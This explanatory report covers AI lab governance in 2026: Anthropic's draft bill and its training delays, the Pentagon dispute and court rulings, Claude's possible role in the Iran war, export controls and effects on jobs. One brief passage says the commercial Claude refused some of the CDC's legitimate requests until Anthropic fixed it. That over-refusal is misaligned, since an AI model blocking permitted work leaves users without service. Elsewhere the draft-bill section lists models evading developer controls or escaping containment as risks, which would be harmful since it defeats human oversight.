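Anthropic had been asking lawmakers for federal rules since June. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

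The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and state legislatures and courts would lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July, although the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research were better.

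The word "imminent" is a poor fit for the danger Amodei himself had warned of in September, a catastrophic swarm of agents that might be possible in six to twelve months. A judge might well refuse to call that imminent, and by the time the danger was imminent, it could be too late to stop the model.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and that other safety advocates complained it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted him as saying that the draft left out any limit on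 pace because the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

In November, Anthropic began selling its shares on the Nasdaq. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

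Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and give evaluators access like an employee's. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. The law would also include the waiting period and the capability thresholds. Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic's position on state laws had become much stricter in about six weeks. Criticism of the draft probably contributed, and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections may have too.

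The essay also describes what Anthropic is doing without a law:

- **Delayed training.** The company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei could extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
- **A waiting period.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work.
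- **Staff.** Dozens of technical employees have moved from building models to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders.
- **Releases.** New frontier models will not go on general sale until Anthropic has better filters against misuse.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic risks in the race, but six weeks is a small contribution to alignment, about a ninth of the shorter period he had hoped to gain in September.

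The 14-day wait is smaller still. If a new model would make researchers 20% faster, two weeks without it would set them back by little more than two days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by at most 12 weeks. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only safe response is to stop the car. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step. It could be useful as an experiment, since a lab has to learn how to keep its own researchers from using a model before a law can require it.

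| Proposal | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Limit on speed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | The company | None | Signed and voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | None | Anthropic has promised changes |
| Amodei's proposed law | Government or licensed testers, evaluators inside each lab | The testers | Wait of 60 to 90 days, capability thresholds | An outline |
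| Anthropic's own steps | Evaluators inside the company | The company | Wait of 14 days, training delay of at least six weeks | Under way as experiments |

Development continued, and by November OpenAI had followed Astra with the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had moved from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic covers the weeks when the company's chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. The September calls therefore had no visible effect on speed before Anthropic's delay at the end of November, though nobody can know how fast the labs would have gone without them.

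Outside checks made more progress than limits on speed. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. The White House set a December deadline for hiring outside auditors, which gives the accord's third layer some of the force it lacked in September.

### Were the labs sincere?

Sceptics point first to the timing. Anthropic's June proposal came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares, and soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted the same coincidence. A company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the technology is powerful. But the timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic was raising money or preparing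 to sell shares for much of 2026, so almost any warning that year would have come close to a financial event.

Karpf (2026) makes a better argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf thinks Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that a rule slowing all labs equally would keep it in front. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should set its own speed. Self-interest explains Anthropic's position better than it explains why rivals agreed. Whether a slowdown favors the leader also depends on the rule. Capability thresholds would stop the most advanced lab first and let the others catch up, so a leader that only wanted to protect its position would have chosen a different rule.

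In the November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic can influence other companies more strongly when it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". For example, he says, Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and those companies then become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the method but thinks Anthropic's idea of good safety is still woefully inadequate. If he is right, spreading that idea isn't worth drawing rivals into a faster race.

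The labs' sacrifices are more informative than their statements. OpenAI delayed its sale of shares, which looks costly, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic moved senior researchers away from the work that earns its revenue. Its shares then rose about 7% on the news, Nolan reported, whereas AI shares had fallen in September when the whole industry talked of slowing down. Many things move share prices, but the contrast suggests that investors saw little danger in a six-week delay and much more in a common rule. Anthropic could not have been sure of that reaction beforehand, so the rise does not prove that the delay was a publicity exercise.

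Amodei has said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to break encryption. The company has not confirmed them, and some experts think they were exaggerated or mistaken. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, which is another reason to want evaluators who can publish their findings.

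The draft bill is the strongest evidence of self-interest, because in it Anthropic privately wrote down the rules it was prepared to accept. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's verdict that Anthropic feared rules aimed at itself more than it worried about the government's ability to restrain everyone. Anthropic had some reason for that fear, since the government had forced its best models offline in June. The draft is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic would accept any limit that also bound its rivals. More likely, Anthropic sincerely fears the technology but trusts itself more than the government to decide when to stop. Amodei's proposed law would give that decision to outside testers, even during training. If Anthropic includes that power in its revised bill, the bill will be better evidence of sincerity than either essay.

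## How far a lab can influence governments, war and rival countries

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Months later, Anthropic drafted a law for the government to apply to AI labs.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Under the terms described in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military users had more freedom than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude in offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic always prohibited its use for mass surveillance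 of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. A developer is well placed to judge reliability, and a better model could remove that objection. The surveillance argument is more political because it implies that the law permits too much, which is normally for legislators to decide. Still, Anthropic was only declining to supply a service, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

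On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

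Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump's order the next day gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The Pentagon also said it had lost trust in the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real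 time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. This was the Pentagon's most practical objection, because a commander has good reason not to wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

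| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A 2010 law on national security systems | A 2018 law on technology that agencies buy |
| Whose interference counts as a risk? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Can Anthropic control Claude? | Not once it has delivered the model | Yes, by training limits into each new version |
| Did the Pentagon have to consider milder measures? | Yes, and nothing showed that it had | Yes, but it could reasonably choose a clean break |
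| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon |

The rulings conflict largely because they apply different laws. The 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the panel's majority held that good intentions make no difference. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. Both rulings can therefore stand, and Anthropic remains shut out under the 2018 law.

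The courts disagreed about free speech for reasons the laws do not explain. The Northern District of California found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. One of them had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Hegseth had told the department in January to put the "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the refusal was the cause. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying it for unrelated work. On that second point, the California court has the better argument.

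The courts' findings about control are consistent if we distinguish training a model from using it. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. Its two limits on the Pentagon's use existed only in the contract. But training can make the model itself refuse a government user's requests. In 2025 the American public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A lab therefore has the most control over a military customer before delivery, and afterwards it relies on the customer to keep to the contract.

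The appeals ruling also weakens other labs. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but the majority's reading of "any person" does cover a supplier that openly states its limits. Anthropic makes a similar point in asking for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

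Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal the California ruling. A week after that ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

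### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its limits but did not get the Pentagon to accept them. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". Several companies can supply the military with a frontier model, so a single refusal mostly changes whose model it uses.

The refusal cost Anthropic less than first feared. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but its annualized revenue has since reached $81 billion. A lab of its size can evidently survive a break with the military, though a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not.

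Anthropic had more leverage when it held something the government could not yet get elsewhere. On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. According to press reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were already starting to use it. Meanwhile, the government was telling a court that it couldn't trust the company. But this kind of leverage fades quickly. OpenAI had a comparable model before the end of the month.

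A lab with little leverage over its government can't rely on the courts to make up for it during a war. In March, Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the designation. The judges refused, after weighing one company's financial losses against interference in how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Claude was still part of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). Maven, made by the software company Palantir, helps officers find and select targets. Newsweek reported in November that it helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

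One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. American officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude contributed.

In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he, too, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. This is consistent with the evidence in court that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models. Without being able to see this, the company could not have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting its two limits.

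Even if the lab had won the contract dispute outright, such a strike would still have been possible. A system is not waging autonomous war if a person approves each target, however little time that person has. At 1,000 targets a day, 50 officers sharing the approvals around the clock would each have about 72 minutes per target, while five officers would have about seven. A limit that addressed this danger would have to cover how long people take to check a target and how recent their information is. To enforce it, a lab would need some right to inspect the records, which the Pentagon would be even less likely to accept than the two limits it rejected.

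In September, Anthropic disclosed that an account linked to Iran had also used Claude to study American naval forces, as Ynet's *Iran used American AI to track US Navy ships in the Middle East* (2026) reported. According to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), the users had Claude help build a program that tracked ships from public data. They also compiled "targeting handbooks" with the names of American personnel, taken from captions on military photographs, and researched weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control equipment.

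Anthropic does not know whether Iran used any of this in an operation. It closed the account only after the users had produced the handbooks. It still had more control over them than over the Pentagon, because the Iranian users worked through its public service, where it can monitor and close accounts.

### How capabilities reach other countries

Closing accounts works only against people who depend on the lab's own service. A rival country can build comparable models itself, and it often learns how from the leading labs.

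| Channel | What a rival gains | What a lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The whole model | Decide not to publish, since it cannot recall the model later |
| Distillation | Answers to use as training material | Find and block suspicious accounts |
| Publication | Methods and results | Delay papers or leave out details |
| Departing staff | Experience of what works | Offer reasons to stay and limit who knows what |
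| Theft | The model or the recipe for training it | Improve security |

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so it does not require access to the stronger model's parameters. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Chinese start-ups in February averaged about 670 conversations each. A busy legitimate customer could have that many, so a lab has to look for patterns across accounts. Distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead, because the imitator learns mainly what the stronger model can already do.

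American and Chinese labs both publish research that their rivals can use. American researchers described the scaling laws that guide developers everywhere, and in January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a reasoning model and explained how it had trained the model. A lab that publishes nothing slows its rivals but also denies outsiders one way to check its safety work.

A lab can control its papers more easily than its staff. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, so one person who leaves can take a lot of knowledge with them, including which expensive experiments failed. Californian law generally lets employees join a competitor, so a lab there can protect specific secrets but cannot stop former staff from using their experience.

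How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the period and the ability measured. Epoch AI's seven-month average goes back to 2023. Its four-month figure for open-weight models in 2026 is probably closer to the current gap in general ability, because the best of those models are now Chinese. The gap in cyberattack skill is wider. An American lab that withholds a dangerous model can therefore expect to delay a Chinese equivalent by months at most, and not at all if another American lab releases one first.

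### The export rules of October and November

Governments can block the supply of chips, which no lab controls. Chinese labs got round earlier American controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

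Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. This gives a rough idea of how much the rule could widen the lag. Going from a release every six months to one every year would raise the average age of a lab's newest model from three months to six. If each new model were still as close to the frontier at release as it is now, the average lag would grow by about three months. It would grow by more if the chip shortage also made each model weaker.

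The rule's effect depends on enforcement. According to PBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Congress was considering stricter controls that week as part of its annual defence bill.

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. It would therefore do little to stop Chinese open-weight models from spreading, but would give Beijing more say over what its labs build overseas. Until the final list takes effect, exporters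 of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

American labs wanted chip controls, but it's hard to show that they caused the November rule. Amodei's support for tighter controls may have helped, but Washington had been tightening them since October 2022 and might have closed the data centre loophole without him. The labs may have had more influence on the crackdown on distillation, which The Business Times also describes. They were the ones who could see distillation happening, and they had complained about it publicly.

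Companies can also turn the government against each other's models. Iran Herald's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised security concerns about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with senior officials before the government restricted the models in June. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had a financial interest in keeping the models on sale. If the account is right, Jassy's warning helped to prompt the decision that took them offline, though the timing alone cannot show that it was decisive.

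### How fear of a rival's lead could start a war

Export controls are meant to keep a rival behind. They can also convince the rival that it is about to lose, and a country that expects to grow weaker may see a reason to fight early.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two states might fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose they dispute something worth 100 to each, and fighting would lose each of them 10 whoever wins. If they agree that the odds are even, each expects 40 from fighting, so an equal split, which gives each 50, is better for both. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

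AI makes such mistakes more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government can count planes and missiles but has only unreliable tests for AI. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

War can also break out when both sides judge the odds correctly but expect them to change. Suppose a state is contesting a prize worth 100, and war would cost it 10. It has an even chance of winning today but expects only a 20% chance once its rival has superintelligence. Fighting is worth 40 to it now but would be worth only 10 later, so the rival could then force it to accept a settlement worth little more than 10. The rival might promise a better deal today, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

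Nuclear weapons change this calculation by making war far more destructive. If each side would lose 90 from fighting instead of 10, a war now would be worth minus 40, and even a bad settlement would be better. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the main question is whether AI could make those weapons useless. Some analysts fear that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that stops every missile. Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. His view is supported by the fact that a country needs only a few surviving missiles to make an attack on it ruinous for the attacker.

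Sceptics such as Fearon also stress that a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it affects the balance of power, which would give a state time to notice a new weapon and respond. His argument is weaker where he questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. As Rendall and colleagues reply, a threat that is hard to conceive of may still be probable.

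Their stronger reply is that false fears can be dangerous too. A government that wrongly believed its missiles were vulnerable might fire early in a crisis, or hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for retaliation, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want a similar one. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

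Disbelief in superintelligence may be keeping the risk of a preventive war low for now. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them unlikely to start a nuclear crisis over it. If labs persuade their own government that superintelligence is near, that government may become more careful, but a foreign government that hears the same warning has more reason to fear falling behind.

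AI could also make war less likely. It could help inspectors monitor arms control agreements, give leaders better information in a crisis and perhaps help states make promises that they cannot easily break. Ferguson wants the superpowers to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control, as they did with nuclear weapons, and thinks this would also ease the pressure on companies. In September Washington took steps towards a hotline, which is a small move towards détente. But the major nuclear arms treaties came only after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war, which makes a quick agreement on AI seem less likely.

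### Did the labs promote the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and colleagues argue in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026) that technology companies themselves promoted the idea of a race between the United States and China. The companies had reasons to promote it. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train freely on copyrighted material and American ones could not. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 that policy should speed up innovation in the United States and slow its rivals.

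Ferguson describes Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman supports. The fund has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Anthropic also cites competition with China, but to justify chip controls. The difference suggests that companies fit the threat from China to policies they already wanted.

But the companies did not start the contest. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, more than a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. The labs intensified the rivalry and gave it a particular goal, superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to reach it.

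Officials also depend on the companies for expertise. The American government's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top lab earns. A government with so few experts is more likely to accept the industry's account of how close a rival is.

People the labs don't control have since used the race argument for their own ends. In May, Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had opposed the order. On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. When the heads of four leading labs called for a slowdown in September, officials dismissed the idea. Companies had been able to use fear of China to win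 support for speed, but they could not reverse that support when they changed their minds.

### The atomic bomb and recombinant DNA

Something similar happened to the scientists who started the Manhattan Project. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not have one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

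In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the atomic bomb in an uninhabited place before using it against Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Four leading physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Leo Szilard then collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, who probably never saw it. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August. The scientists had more success after the war, when their lobbying helped put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

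Biologists did better in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared this might create dangerous new microbes. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that increased with the estimated danger, such as using sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The American government turned these precautions into guidelines the next year and relaxed them as evidence of safety built up.

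Asilomar worked partly because scientists acted before governments and companies had much at stake. The scientists also controlled their own experiments, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists had built a weapon that belonged to a government at war. Ferguson quotes the political scientist Andy Hall on what effective regulation needs: independent experts, a penalty for refusing to take part, broad participation and an outside authority that can enforce the result. The biologists had most of this. The National Institutes of Health funded much of the research and could withdraw money from laboratories that ignored the guidelines.

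AI labs are in a stronger position than the Manhattan Project's scientists were, because they own their models and can refuse to supply them. But one lab's refusal cannot stop the military from using AI, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within hours. The army had nowhere else to get an atomic bomb, so the scientists might have stopped the project by leaving together.

Asilomar is a better precedent for what labs could do together, but AI labs are in a much harder position. No single funder can discipline them, and they have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Biologists could also do useful work inside sealed laboratories, whereas AI labs make money from models that millions of people use outside the lab.

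The meeting at Asilomar also did not address biological warfare. Soviet scientists took part while their government was building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. An agreement among AI labs would have the same gap if it did not cover military projects, and only governments can open those to inspection.

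## How far a lab can influence jobs, wealth and growth

A lab can refuse to supply an army, but it can't approve every use of its model in an economy with millions of employers. It seldom knows whether a customer wants the model to replace staff or help them. Its influence over jobs therefore depends mostly on what other people decide.

### From a new model to the job market

| Step | Who decides | What the lab can still change |
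|---|---|---|
| Capability | The lab | Which abilities it trains and when it releases them |
| Price | The lab, under pressure from rivals | Charges and discounts, within narrow limits |
| Adoption | Employers | Product design and training for customers |
| Hiring and output | Employers and the people who buy from them | Advice and published data |
| Political reaction | Voters and governments | Warnings, proposals, lobbying and donations |

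A lab worried about jobs could charge more to slow adoption, but its customers could then switch to a rival or to an open-weight model a few months behind. It could also forbid customers to lay people off because of its model, but this would be very hard to enforce, because a customer could give another reason for the layoffs or stop hiring instead. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) likewise argues that any firm slowing down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not".

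Whether a firm cuts jobs after adopting AI depends largely on demand for what it sells. Suppose 100 people answer customers' questions and AI lets each of them answer twice as many. The firm needs only 50 of them if the number of questions stays the same, but all 100 if cheaper service doubles demand. Anthropic trains its business customers and encourages them to do more with the staff they have. That may persuade some managers to keep their staff, but it can't create demand for what their firms sell.

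### What the figures show

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. Unemployment was 4.0% in November (HRD America, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

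| Measure | Latest figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI | 208,000 since May 2023 | Hiring freezes and posts left empty |
| Workplaces using AI | 25.0% | How much work the AI does |
| Unemployment | 4.0% in November | Lower pay, and people who have stopped looking for work |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | 195,000 a week in early November, a record low | People who never got a first job |
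| Construction jobs linked to data centres | 319,000 above trend | The jobs end when the buildings are finished |

The layoff count depends on what companies choose to announce. A company with weak sales may prefer to blame AI, while one that is replacing people with AI may keep quiet. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. AI's capabilities did not fall by anything like that much, so the monthly counts are a poor measure of what it can do. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs.

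AI adoption is very uneven across industries. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Goldman finds weaker job growth and higher unemployment in the industries that use it most, but this does not prove that AI is the cause, because some of those industries may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Anthropic notes in its labour market research that causes are easier to identify when effects are large and sudden, as they were with COVID-19. A gradual fall in hiring due to AI is harder to separate from the effects of high interest rates or a weak economy.

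The clearest signs so far of AI's effect on jobs concern people trying to get work. In *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, Faisal (2026) reports that an August study from Stanford found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Layoff counts leave out young people who cannot get a first job. Among people who lose a job, workers aged 35 and over are affected most, and finding a new job takes about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

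Most of the losses may also come later. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists expect AI to displace up to 9% of workers, mainly during economic slowdowns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk or machine operator, similarly fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Goldman does not forecast a recession for 2027, so next year's figures may not settle the question either.

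How quickly jobs are lost matters as much as how many are lost. Nine percent of American payroll jobs is about 14 million. Losing them over ten years would add 120,000 layoffs a month, about 8% more than usual. Losing them in a two-year slump would add 600,000 a month, nearly 40% more. Unemployment offices and retraining schemes could probably cope with the slower losses, but they would struggle with the faster ones.

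Economic growth shows little sign yet of speeding up. The writer Richard Hanania points out that the world economy grew by 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 3.2% in the 2010s. Those years mostly came before agents that can finish a day's work, so they are weak evidence of how such agents will affect growth. In the United States, AI has so far affected growth mostly through spending on hardware and data centres.

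### What the labs forecast

Amodei gave the best-known warning in May 2025, when he said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% in one to five years. That period runs until May 2030, so today's unemployment rate of 4.0% does not prove him wrong. But even 10% unemployment would mean about ten million more people out of work within three and a half years.

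Amodei's tone changed in May 2026, when he appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at a press briefing on financial services and invoked the Jevons paradox (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Amodei suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become ten times as productive.

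In that case, everyone would keep their job only if customers bought ten times as much. They might well do that with software, but are unlikely to with tax returns.

Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei's tone changed either because he had changed his mind or because gloomy forecasts had become politically damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Neither explanation fits Amodei's next essay very well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and that the technology's pace might overwhelm the Jevons effect. He probably changed only his emphasis in May, since he raised the worry about speed both times.

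Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, was much calmer in July. Unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs include many tasks Claude automates than among people in less exposed jobs. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. One reason is that Claude cannot do all the tasks in any occupation the American government lists.

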